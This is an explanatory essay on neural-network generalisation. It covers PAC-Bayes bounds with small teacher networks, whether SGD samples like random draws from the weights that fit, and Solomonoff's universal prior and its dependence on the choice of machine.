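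Deeper networks pay more for their unused units, because every copied unit has to ignore all the unused units in the layer before it. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, copying a teacher with 10 units per layer fixes about 10,000 of the million weights. The cost falls if each unit also has an adjustable number that multiplies its weighted sum, as in some common designs. Setting this number and the unit's constant term to zero switches the unit off, and its incoming weights no longer matter. The requirement is then about 2,100 fixed values. In general, if layer *l* has *t*ₗ units in the teacher and *s*ₗ in the student,

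ln(1/*p*) ≤ ln *Q* × Σ (*t*ₗ*t*ₗ₋₁ + 2*s*ₗ),

where the sum runs over the layers. The theorem requires the teacher and student to have the same number of layers, and each hidden unit to output zero when its input is zero, as a ReLU does. The labels must also match the teacher's output exactly.

Buzaglo and colleagues asked how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to account for the performance of real image classifiers. A teacher with about 241,000 weights would be small enough to account for ResNet18's error of about 30% on the ImageNet photographs, and one with about 159,000 for ResNet50's error of about 25%. Networks of these sizes could compute complicated functions, so it isn't absurd to think such teachers exist. But nobody knows whether they do, and it's hard to find out by training small networks directly, because they are much harder to train than large ones.

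The result also depends on how the weights encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with strings of bits that describe functions, where everything after an "END" marker is ignored. If all strings of 1,000 bits are equally likely, a function with a 100-bit description, including the marker, has a prior of at least 2^−100, because the other 900 bits can take any value. This prior favours simple functions. If we instead cut off the unused bits and give equal weight to every valid description of up to 1,000 bits, the distribution is still uniform, but short descriptions get no more weight than long ones. Simple functions are then no longer favoured, and the number of examples required depends on the longest descriptions we allow.

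The first method also depends on drawing a string at random. If we looked for the single most probable string that fits, we would have no reason to prefer the simple function, because all the strings are equally probable.

### Wrong labels and imperfect teachers

Real data contain mistakes, and a network that fits them perfectly has to fit the mistakes too. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study random networks that fit every label when some are wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and chance flips each one with probability 10%, whatever the input. As the data grow, the expected error of the random network on new labels with the same noise approaches

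2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

No method could get an error below 10%, and guessing would give 50%. We would see an error of 18% if the network were wrong about the true label for 10% of new inputs, because the network disagrees with the noisy label whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. Researchers call this tempered overfitting because fitting the wrong training labels makes the predictions worse but doesn't ruin them.

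The PAC-Bayes bound helps explain why the damage doesn't disappear with more data. Harel and colleagues construct a network that fits the noisy labels by computing the teacher's function and reversing the answer for each mislabelled example. They show that storing the list of reversals takes about 0.47 bits per example when 10% of the labels are wrong. P(*S*) is therefore at least about 2^(−0.47*n*), ignoring smaller terms, and the bound on the error approaches 1 − 2^−0.47, or 28%. This matches the limit they prove for noise that can depend on the input. The 18% figure requires independent noise and a more precise argument.

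Harel and colleagues' theorem applies to a rather unusual kind of network, with weights that are all 0 or 1, units that output 0 or 1, and at least 16 layers. The layers must be wider than about *n*^(3/4), and the total number of units must be small compared with *n* for the bound to be useful. The network can still have more weights than examples, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

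Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, drop the requirement for a perfect teacher. They give a short PAC-Bayes proof of the result by Buzaglo and colleagues and extend it to a sampler that doesn't have to fit every example. This sampler draws weights from a Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by *e*^(−β*r*), where *r* is the training error and β controls how strongly the sampler avoids errors. For any teacher, the drawn network's error is at most the teacher's error plus a penalty that grows with the teacher's size.

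We can therefore pick whichever teacher gives the best trade-off. Let *C*(ε) be the size of the smallest network with error ε. Dziugaite and Roy bound the sampled network's error by the smallest value, over all choices of ε, of

ε + O(√(ε*C*(ε)/*n*)),

where O hides a constant factor. If halving the error requires a teacher twice as large, the bound falls as 1/√*n*, so 100 times as much data reduces it to a tenth. If halving the error requires a teacher eight times as large, the bound falls as 1/*n*^(1/4), and the same increase in data reduces it only to about a third.

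Dziugaite and Roy also reason in the other direction, from measured error to the size of the teacher. Measurements on standard benchmarks show how quickly the error of real networks falls as the data grows. If it falls more slowly than the bound for a given *C*(ε), the data must need larger teachers than that *C*(ε) allows. This inference depends on the assumption that trained networks do at least as well as the sampled ones.

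*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) gives a generalisation bound for a single draw from a Gibbs posterior. The bound improves when the weight settings with similar or lower training error have a large total prior probability. When the inverse temperature β is larger than the number of examples, any useful bound must depend on the data, because sampling from the posterior can then fit random labels too.

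### Continuous weights

Counting exact copies of the teacher doesn't work when weights can take any value in a range, because the settings that contain one have zero volume. Buzaglo and colleagues have a result for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but it requires the training inputs to keep a minimum distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units or its output change sign. In their tests on generic inputs, this distance was close to the limits of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

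Madhow and Wang's theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth. It concerns uniform draws from the bounded weight settings that fit, meaning that the network's output on every training input is within a small tolerance of the label. The teacher must match the true function to within half that tolerance on every possible input, so the copied weights can vary slightly and the student will still fit. The student's unused units have strongly negative constant terms, so they output zero, and the weights leading out of them can take any allowed value. The weights from the copied units into the unused ones must be small but can vary within a narrow range. Together these settings have a positive volume.

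The rest of the argument resembles the three-step proof. Madhow and Wang compare the volume of the bad settings that fit with the total volume of the settings that fit. If the teacher has width *w* and depth *d*, and the student has width *W* and depth *D*, the probability that the student's output for a new input misses the true value by more than the tolerance is, with high probability, at most of order

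*wdWD*/*n*,

up to logarithmic factors. For a teacher of width 10 and depth 3 inside a student of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product *wdWD* is 300,000, while the student has about nine million weights. The factor *d* is there because small changes in the weights can grow as they pass through the teacher's layers. Some teachers are more stable than this, and for them the bound is better.

The result extends to data in which an adversary has changed *m* of the labels by a limited amount, but the bound becomes roughly *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. This is much weaker than the result for binary weights, because it includes the fraction of wrong labels multiplied by the student's width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, that product is 10, and a bound on a probability is useless unless it is below 1. The theorem is therefore informative only when wrong labels are very rare or the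 network is narrow.

### What the theorems assume

All these guarantees depend on the true function being close to one that a small network can compute. The mathematics doesn't explain why real-world functions should be like this. When the labels are random, usually no small network can reproduce them, and the bounds become useless, as they should.

They also apply only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and they limit only the average error over that distribution. If one input in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a function that is wrong on all of those inputs and right on all others has an error of only 0.01%, so it counts as good when ε is 5%. Setting ε to 0.01%, so that any function with a larger error counts as bad, raises the requirement in our first example from 1,531 to about 785,000 training examples. If the unusual inputs never occur in the training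 distribution, no amount of training data can guarantee good predictions on them.

Finally, the theorems are about random sampling, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Madhow and Wang call this unrealistic learning rule the main limitation of their work, though it lets them separate the effect of the network's design from that of the training method. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that an algorithm can generalise badly only if it has a substantial chance of reaching the small set of bad settings. In our first example, doubling the data to 3,062 examples reduces the bad share of the posterior to less than 10^−36, so training would have to favour the bad settings enormously to reach them often. Such a strong bias is possible, since training with poisoned examples does find bad settings.

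Random sampling can also succeed where gradient descent struggles. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits, and the correct output is 1 if an unknown selection of about half the bits contains an odd number of 1s. A ReLU network with at most 100 hidden units can compute this function using whole-number weights from −128 to 127. If the student has 1,000 hidden units and draws its weights uniformly from those numbers, the function's prior is at least about 2^−89,000. The theorem still guarantees that about 1.2 million examples, out of about 10^30 possible inputs, are enough for good predictions. Gradient descent has almost no information to work with on this problem, because the direction that reduces the average error is nearly the same whichever bits are in the selection.

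## Do trained networks behave like random draws from the weights that fit?

Theorems about random draws apply to real networks only if training reaches each function roughly as often as random sampling would. Checking this requires distinguishing three distributions over functions. The initial distribution, or induced prior, comes from drawing weights at random without using any data. The posterior comes from drawing weights in the same way and keeping only those that fit the training data. The trained distribution comes from drawing starting weights at random, training the network until it fits, and recording the function it computes. A function's trained probability, which is the share of starting points that lead to it, can differ from its posterior probability, which is the share of the fitting volume it occupies.

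We can compare the trained distribution with the posterior in a network with two weights. Suppose its output is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 1. The weights fit if *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ keeps its starting value. If we draw both starting weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, the trained distribution and the posterior are identical.

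Now suppose the standard deviation is 1 for *w*₁ and 3 for *w*₂. The output on the new input *a* = 1, *b* = −1 is *w*₁ − *w*₂. It is positive half the time after training, as it was before, but only about 34% of the time in the posterior, because *w*₂ varies more and so probably accounts for most of the sum. Even in this tiny network, whether training matches random sampling depends on how we draw the starting weights.

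### Comparing trained networks with a Bayesian approximation

In their 2020 experiments, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and a million random starts, and stopped each run after the first epoch (pass through the data) that ended with no training errors. They then recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10^30 ways. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks.

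The two sets of samples were very similar. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior samples. The two sets shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in each set, and each labelling's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The match was also good for convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

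Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the enormous differences in volume between functions. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, more starting points will probably lead to it, even if training doesn't sample exactly by volume. This explanation predicts a weaker match when the volumes differ less, and they found a weaker match when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The labellings found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

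The agreement on clean data is less surprising than the number of possible labellings makes it seem. The researchers also found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore approximately determined by 100 separate error rates, one per image. Two accurate methods that tend to err on the same images will produce many of the same labellings, even if they work quite differently.

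Training settings also affected the error. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, the error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the researchers increased the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) from 32 to 512. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this change. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. They offer the posterior only as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, not of how to make a network that already generalises do better.

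### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling ordinary networks directly. One of their methods, guess and check, draws random weights until they fit the training data. It uses no gradients, so it can't benefit from any bias that gradient descent introduces. They found that this and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

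Guess and check is practical only for very small training sets. With two classes and 16 examples, a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting, and each further example halves that chance. Random networks can fit more or less often than this, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They used up to 32 handwritten digits or 24 CIFAR-10 photographs, always from two classes. In one experiment, they collected 2,000 trained and 2,000 randomly drawn small convolutional networks, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

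| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard smaller scale | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used weights between −1 and 1, a much wider range than engineers would normally choose. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already close to zero. The gradients are then tiny, and SGD practically stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change the labels they assign.

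This is strong evidence against the idea that the posterior alone determines what training finds. The posterior over labellings is the same at both scales, but the accuracy of the trained networks differs by almost 13 percentage points, so the posterior can match the trained distribution at one scale at most. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the data, but further training improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way.

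The two groups also differ over width. Chiang and colleagues compared random networks with similar training losses and found that wider ones generalised better. Before comparing losses, they divided each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss. Peleg and Hein argue that losses corrected this way aren't comparable across widths. They divided instead by an estimate of how sharply the output changes with the input, and the trend reversed. When they didn't group networks by loss, extra width improved generalisation under SGD but generally made little difference under guess and check. Extra depth made generalisation worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under SGD.

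*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check generalises worse as width increases but better as depth increases.

### Estimating volumes with simulated molecules

Guessing weights at random doesn't work for larger training sets, but physicists have methods for measuring regions too rare to find by chance. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a network's weights like the positions of molecules and its training loss like their energy. They used molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance; the logarithm of this volume is the entropy. They confined the weights to a box to keep the volumes finite.

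Across four tasks, the high-entropy networks with low training loss generally did better than those trained by SGD. With 250 handwritten digits, for example, typical accuracy was about 76% for the high-entropy networks and 68% for the SGD-trained ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had earlier also found very high test accuracy in typical networks that fit the training data, on the easier task of separating points on spirals.

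Random sampling did even better than training in these experiments, which supports the claim that most of the fitting volume generalises well. This is also evidence against the claim that SGD samples by volume, because SGD would then have done as well as random sampling. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger difference in networks that show grokking, where good generalisation appears long after the network has fitted the training data. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass, with the network stuck in a solution that doesn't generalise.

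The advantage of high-entropy networks was greater in narrow networks and had disappeared by a width of 1,000 units in one task. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD but has little effect on random sampling.

### The Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because the training sets differed in size. They therefore measured volumes in networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. In these networks, volume is a count of weight settings. A network with *N* weights has 2^*N* settings, and they wanted to find *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of settings that classify *A* training images and *Q* test images correctly. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so checking every setting was impossible.

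The Wang-Landau method, which two physicists published in 2001, estimates these counts by a random walk through the settings. Suppose 1,000 settings have a test accuracy of 70% and only one has 80%. A walk that moved freely would spend about 0.1% of its time at the rare setting. If we accept every move towards the rare setting but only one in 1,000 of the moves away from it, the walk will spend equal time at each accuracy. The correct acceptance rates therefore reveal the ratio between the counts. The method starts with no knowledge of the counts and adjusts its estimates until the visits are even:

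1. Set every *g*(*A*, *Q*) to 1, and set a correction factor *F* to *e*, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(old)/*g*(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise go back to the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by *F*, and record a visit to that pair. This makes the walk less likely to return to places it has visited often.
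5. When the visits are nearly even, for example when every pair has had at least 80% of the average number, replace *F* with its square root and start a new tally.
6. Stop when *F* is so close to 1 that the estimates barely change.

The result gives the relative sizes of the counts, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit. Pakman and colleagues flipped three to nine weights at a time and stopped when the natural logarithm of *F* reached 2^−17, after 17 square roots. To save time, they gave several walkers overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. Each step still required testing a network on 10,000 images, and the longest run took 645 hours.

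They considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range 10 percentage points wide. They used preliminary runs to place this range around the peak in the counts. Within the range, the counts fell rapidly on either side of the peak, so a random draw would almost certainly land near it, unless there was another, larger peak outside the range.

### Random sampling against gradient descent

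The base network had a convolutional layer with six small filters, a hidden layer of 64 units, and ten outputs. The deeper network had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had 128 hidden units, which doubled the number of weights to 151,862. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with ten classes in each. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of random sampling, followed by that of gradient descent on the full training set.

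| Task and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Digits, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Clothing, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
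| Clothing, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent did better in all 18 comparisons, but its average lead fell from 26.8 percentage points with 30 images to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. The peaks also became narrower as the training set grew, so random fitting networks differed less from one another. Pakman and colleagues propose that this reconciles the earlier results. Many different kinds of network fit a small training set, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones, but the typical fitting network gets closer to what gradient descent finds as examples are added.

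The trend is clear between 30 and 300 images but much less clear after that. From 300 to 600, gradient descent's lead grew for the deeper network on digits. The lead of SGD, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, grew in three of the six cases.

The trend also depends on how we measure the lead. As accuracy rises, both methods make fewer errors, so the gap in percentage points can shrink even if the ratio of their errors stays the same. Measured by this ratio, gradient descent's lead grew on digits, where random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors with 30 images and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing its lead shrank, with a ratio of 1.5 to 1.7 at 30 images and 1.2 to 1.6 at 600.

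Training set size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also used small training sets. With 250 digits, they found that random sampling beat SGD by about 8 points. With 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling was 8 to 17 points behind gradient descent. One of the tasks in the molecular simulations had only 40 training points, though these lay on spirals in a plane, where 40 points reveal much more of the pattern than 40 images would. The experiments also differed in weight type, network width and training method, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that using binary weights is a limitation, since most networks have continuous ones.

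### Is volume an explanation?

Pakman and colleagues argue that even if most of the fitting volume generalised well, this would not be a fundamental explanation of generalisation. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" in that role. The claim that generalising networks fill most of the volume is the same as the claim that a random fitting network probably generalises, which is what we wanted to explain. What counts as generalising also depends on the true function, as with the missing row of the two-input table.

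In the single-unit network with 27 weight settings, generalising settings make up 12/13 of the fitting volume if the true function is "always 0", but only 1/13 if it is AND. The network, the data and the volumes are the same in both cases, so the volumes can't explain good generalisation without some fact about the true function.

Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which we can define from the network's design and the distribution of its weights before choosing a task. When the true function is also simple, a large volume of generalising networks follows. This puts the explanation in a better order, though we still have to assume that the true function is simple. The volume hypothesis remains testable despite the objection, because whether most of the fitting volume generalises on a particular task and whether training samples by volume are separate factual questions.

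### How long training remembers its starting point

If training sampled from the posterior, the final network would not depend on where the run started. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how much the scale of the starting weights affects the result. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random starts for each.

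With SGD, a low learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale. But average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this spread almost unchanged. Adam and two other adaptive methods reduced the spread to between 4 and 5 percentage points.

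These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying all the starting weights by a constant therefore hardly changes which class an untrained network predicts. As in Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing the scale of the starting weights greatly changed the distribution of labellings from trained networks, but only slightly changed the distribution from random weights.

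Other settings can also remove the effect of the starting scale on SGD's results. A well-tuned combination of a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images reduced the spread to zero and raised accuracy to 94.2%. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay strength of 0.01 and an average learning rate of 0.005, decay alone would shrink a starting weight to *e*^−5 of its original size, or less than 1%, after 100,000 steps. Das and colleagues argue that such accumulated effects determine how fast the influence of the starting weights fades, and that the number of epochs is a poor guide to this speed.

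The result of training can be independent of the starting scale without being a sample from the posterior. For example, a procedure that always ended at the same function would not depend on its starting point, but it would put all its probability on that function. The experiments do show that predicting the outcome from the initial distribution also requires details of the training procedure. Engineers adopted some of those details because they improve generalisation.

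### The chance of drawing a trained network

A weaker claim might survive these results. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. They think the strong version, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent moves quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so the weights it reaches aren't spread out as the posterior would require. The weaker version, which they find more realistic, is that training reaches each region of low loss with a probability proportional to the region's size under the initial distribution, however the weights are spread within it.

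Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region of weights around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same. They move the weights in a straight line in a random direction until the outputs have changed by more than a small fixed amount, then repeat this in many directions and calculate the volume from the distances. With *n* weights, each direction contributes in proportion to the *n*th power of its distance, so a few very long directions can contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. The simple estimate is therefore usually too small by a factor with millions of digits. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already collects during training.

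For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random starting weights would fall in the region around the trained model is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is nearly 12 zeros for each of its 31 million weights. The volume hypothesis depends on how this region compares in size with others of equally low loss, so the low probability isn't evidence against it. It also isn't the prior probability of the model's function, because distant weight settings can compute the same function.

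Scherlis and Belrose compared the regions in which a poisoned and an ordinary image classifier, each with 3.4 million weights, ended up. The poisoned network's region was smaller, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't measure how often training reaches either region. Scherlis and Belrose also say that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. As a more direct test, they suggest measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given trained behaviour.

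### Larger models and other kinds of training

None of these experiments compares the trained distribution with the posterior for a large language model. The direct comparisons used small classifiers, and those that measured the fitting volume without the infinite-width approximation used at most a few hundred training examples. It is also less clear what the posterior should be for a language model. The model never predicts every next token in its huge collection of training text correctly, so we would have to choose a level of loss that counts as fitting, or reweight the settings by how well they predict.

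Developers usually train language models in several stages, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. The relevant starting distribution for a later stage is therefore very different from the one used to randomly initialise a new network.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, is even further from the cases these tests cover. The system's behaviour affects which situations it meets, so there is no fixed training set that a random draw of weights could fit. Two systems that earn the same reward may also have learned from different experiences. To compare training with random sampling, researchers would first have to define the set of acceptable weights, for example as all weights that earn more than a certain average reward in a given environment.

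## Does counting programs give a measure free of arbitrary choices?

Each measure so far has depended on a choice that can't be made from the data, such as which alternatives to treat as equal or how widely to spread a network's starting weights. Counting programs also requires such a choice, because someone has to pick a programming language, and over any finite amount of data the language can determine the predictions. Once the language is chosen, there is a natural way to pick a program at random. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used it to define a prior over everything a computer can print. This prior gives simple rules more probability, even though its definition doesn't refer to simplicity.

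### Feeding coin flips to a computer

Imagine a computer that reads bits one at a time and prints bits that it can't erase. We feed it the results of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*. A given program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2^−*L*, so

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*L*(*p*)),

where the sum runs over every program *p* that makes the output begin with *x*. A program ends at the last bit the computer has read when it finishes printing *x*, so we never count the same flips twice.

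A computer with only four instructions is enough to show how this works.

| First two bits | What the computer prints |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 forever |
| 01 | 1 forever |
| 10 | 0 and 1 alternately, forever |
| 11 | A copy of the rest of its input |

We can write each function from the two-input table as a string by reading its output column from top to bottom. "Always 0" is then 0000, AND is 0001, and the three known rows are 000. The program 00 prints 0000 and has weight 1/4. The copying instruction can print any four bits with a six-bit program, which has weight 1/64. "Always 0" therefore has a prior of 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64 and AND has 1/64, so AND's posterior is 1/18. It was 1/2 when all functions had equal weight, and 1/13 for the single unit with 27 weight settings.

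All 64 six-bit inputs are equally likely here. "Always 0" gets a large share of them because its program needs only two bits and the other four can be anything, so 16 of the 64 inputs begin with that program. In general, a program of *L* bits takes up a fraction 2^−*L* of all inputs. The "END" marker in the example by Buzaglo and colleagues had the same effect.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give long ones very little. But such a prior could still favour million-bit programs over ten-bit ones. The rule that each extra bit halves the weight comes from choosing each bit with a fair coin flip.

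Solomonoff's prior uses a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer if its input begins with the right instructions. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1, and people often rescale them to add up to 1.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) write that Solomonoff's method arguably solved the problem of induction, and they describe a guarantee. Suppose an *N*-bit program generates the data, and a learner always predicts whichever next bit has more weight. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below the true program's weight of 2^−*N*, so the learner makes at most *N* mistakes, however long the data continue.

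### The line and the memoriser

A puzzle from a reply to Belrose and Pope shows how this prior changes a counting argument. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. A learner could fit them with the line, or memorise each point and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. There seems to be only one way to implement the line but an enormous number of ways to memorise, so the memorisers should have more total weight.

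To check this, suppose a program for the line takes *k* bits. A memoriser takes *c* bits for general instructions, *d* bits for the stored data, and *m* bits for its answers elsewhere. There are 2^*m* memorisers, one for each set of answers, and each has weight 2^−(*c* + *d* + *m*). Their total weight is

2^*m* × 2^−(*c* + *d* + *m*) = 2^−(*c* + *d*),

whatever *m* is. Having more freedom elsewhere makes the memorisers more numerous, but each becomes less probable by the same factor. The line outweighs all of them together if *k* is less than *c* + *d*.

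For example, let *k* be 100, *c* 50, *d* 200 and *m* 1,000. The memorisers have a total weight of 2^−250 and the line has 2^−100, so the line is about 10^45 times as probable. We get the same ratio by counting inputs of 1,250 bits. Of these, 2^1,000 are memorisers and 2^1,150 begin with the program for the line. The puzzle's premise that there is only one way to implement a line is false, but its inference that the kind of program with more total weight is more probable is correct.

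The calculation assumes that the computer ignores any bits after the end of the program. If we instead gave equal weight to every complete program of up to 1,250 bits, without padding, the line would count once and the memorisers 2^1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that specifying arbitrary answers takes the full *m* bits. This is true of almost all sets of answers, because there are too few short programs for more than a tiny fraction of sets to have one.

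Finally, there must be enough data. If each stored point takes 10 bits, the 200 bits above correspond to 20 points. With only four points, the memorisers have a total weight of 2^−90 and are 1,024 times as probable as the line. The line becomes more probable than the memorisers after the fifth point.

A program that follows the line except at one input outside the data is harder to rule out. Suppose there are about a million (2^20) possible combinations of exceptional input and answer, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If it takes another 10 bits to say that there is an exception, these programs together have about 1/1,000 of the line's weight. Further points on the line eliminate only the exceptions at those inputs. The prediction at any particular new input is still very likely to follow the line, but only because exceptions take extra bits to specify in this language.

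### Changing the language

Suppose *s* bits of instructions make machine V simulate machine U. Any program for U then runs on V with *s* extra bits, so V gives every string at least 2^−*s* times the probability that U gives it. The same holds in the other direction, usually with a different number of bits. This is why the lengths of a string's shortest programs on two universal machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, a result called the invariance theorem.

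Sterkenburg points out how much depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in program length per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, but if the sequence is already fixed, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

On the four-instruction computer, we could replace "print 0 forever" with "print 0 three times, then 1 forever". AND's posterior then rises from 1/18 to 17/18. That computer isn't universal, but the same kind of change works on one that is.

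Given a universal machine U, we can build a machine V that reads the first bit of its input. If this bit is 1, V runs U on the rest of the input. If it is 0, V prints the colour reports we would get if all emeralds were grue, which are "green" until 2050 and "blue" afterwards. V is universal, and U's programs need only one extra bit to run on it. But V gives the grue sequence a prior of at least 1/2. If the programs for "always green" have a total weight of 2^−20 on U, their total weight on V is 2^−21. Until 2050, someone who uses V will therefore consider grue about a million times as probable as green, and no number of green emeralds will change the ratio.

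A green emerald in 2050 would refute the grue hypothesis at once. The mistake guarantee still holds for V, with at most one more mistake than for U. But the guarantee only limits the total number of mistakes over an endless future, so we can't use it to tell whether the next prediction will be wrong.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result, that a universal prior can have any distribution over the sequences of any chosen finite length. They also point out that we can read any prior as a preference for short descriptions, because we can give the most probable outcomes the shortest codes. They respond by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has.

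"Print 0 forever" is short in every programming language people use, which is a sensible reason to prefer those languages to V. But that reason comes from our experience of which languages are useful, not from the definition of the prior.

Each universal prior assigns probability 1 to the others' predictions converging with its own, so another common reply is that the choice of prior stops mattering in the long run. But Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

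### Biased coins

The fair coin is also less important than it looks. If the coin lands 0 three-quarters of the time, a program's length no longer determines its weight. On a fixed machine, a program of ten 0s then has a weight of 5.6%, while a program of ten 1s has a weight of about one in a million.

Yet the biased coin gives the same collection of priors. For each universal machine that reads biased flips, there is another that produces exactly the same prior from fair ones. In this case, the second machine can read fair flips in pairs, treat a pair as a 1 only if both flips are 1, and pass the results to the first machine. Sterkenburg presents a general theorem of this kind for any computable measure on the input that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a similar result.

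Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. The method learns every computable pattern because it gives enough weight to every computable hypothesis, whether or not we describe the weights in terms of program length. It is equally unclear what we gain by treating all strings of coin flips alike, which looked like a sound use of the principle of indifference. A defender could answer that fair flips do favour short programs once we have fixed the machine, but then the justification has to come from the choice of machine.

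### A sequence that defeats any computable method

No one can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, because finding M(*x*) requires knowing which programs will eventually print *x*, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Carnap's inductive logic, that no method a computer can run will learn every computable pattern.

For any given method, the proof constructs a sequence that the method never predicts better than guessing, however long the sequence runs. At each step, we run the method to find its probabilities for the next bit, and then choose a bit to which it gave no more than 1/2. Because the method is computable, so is the sequence.

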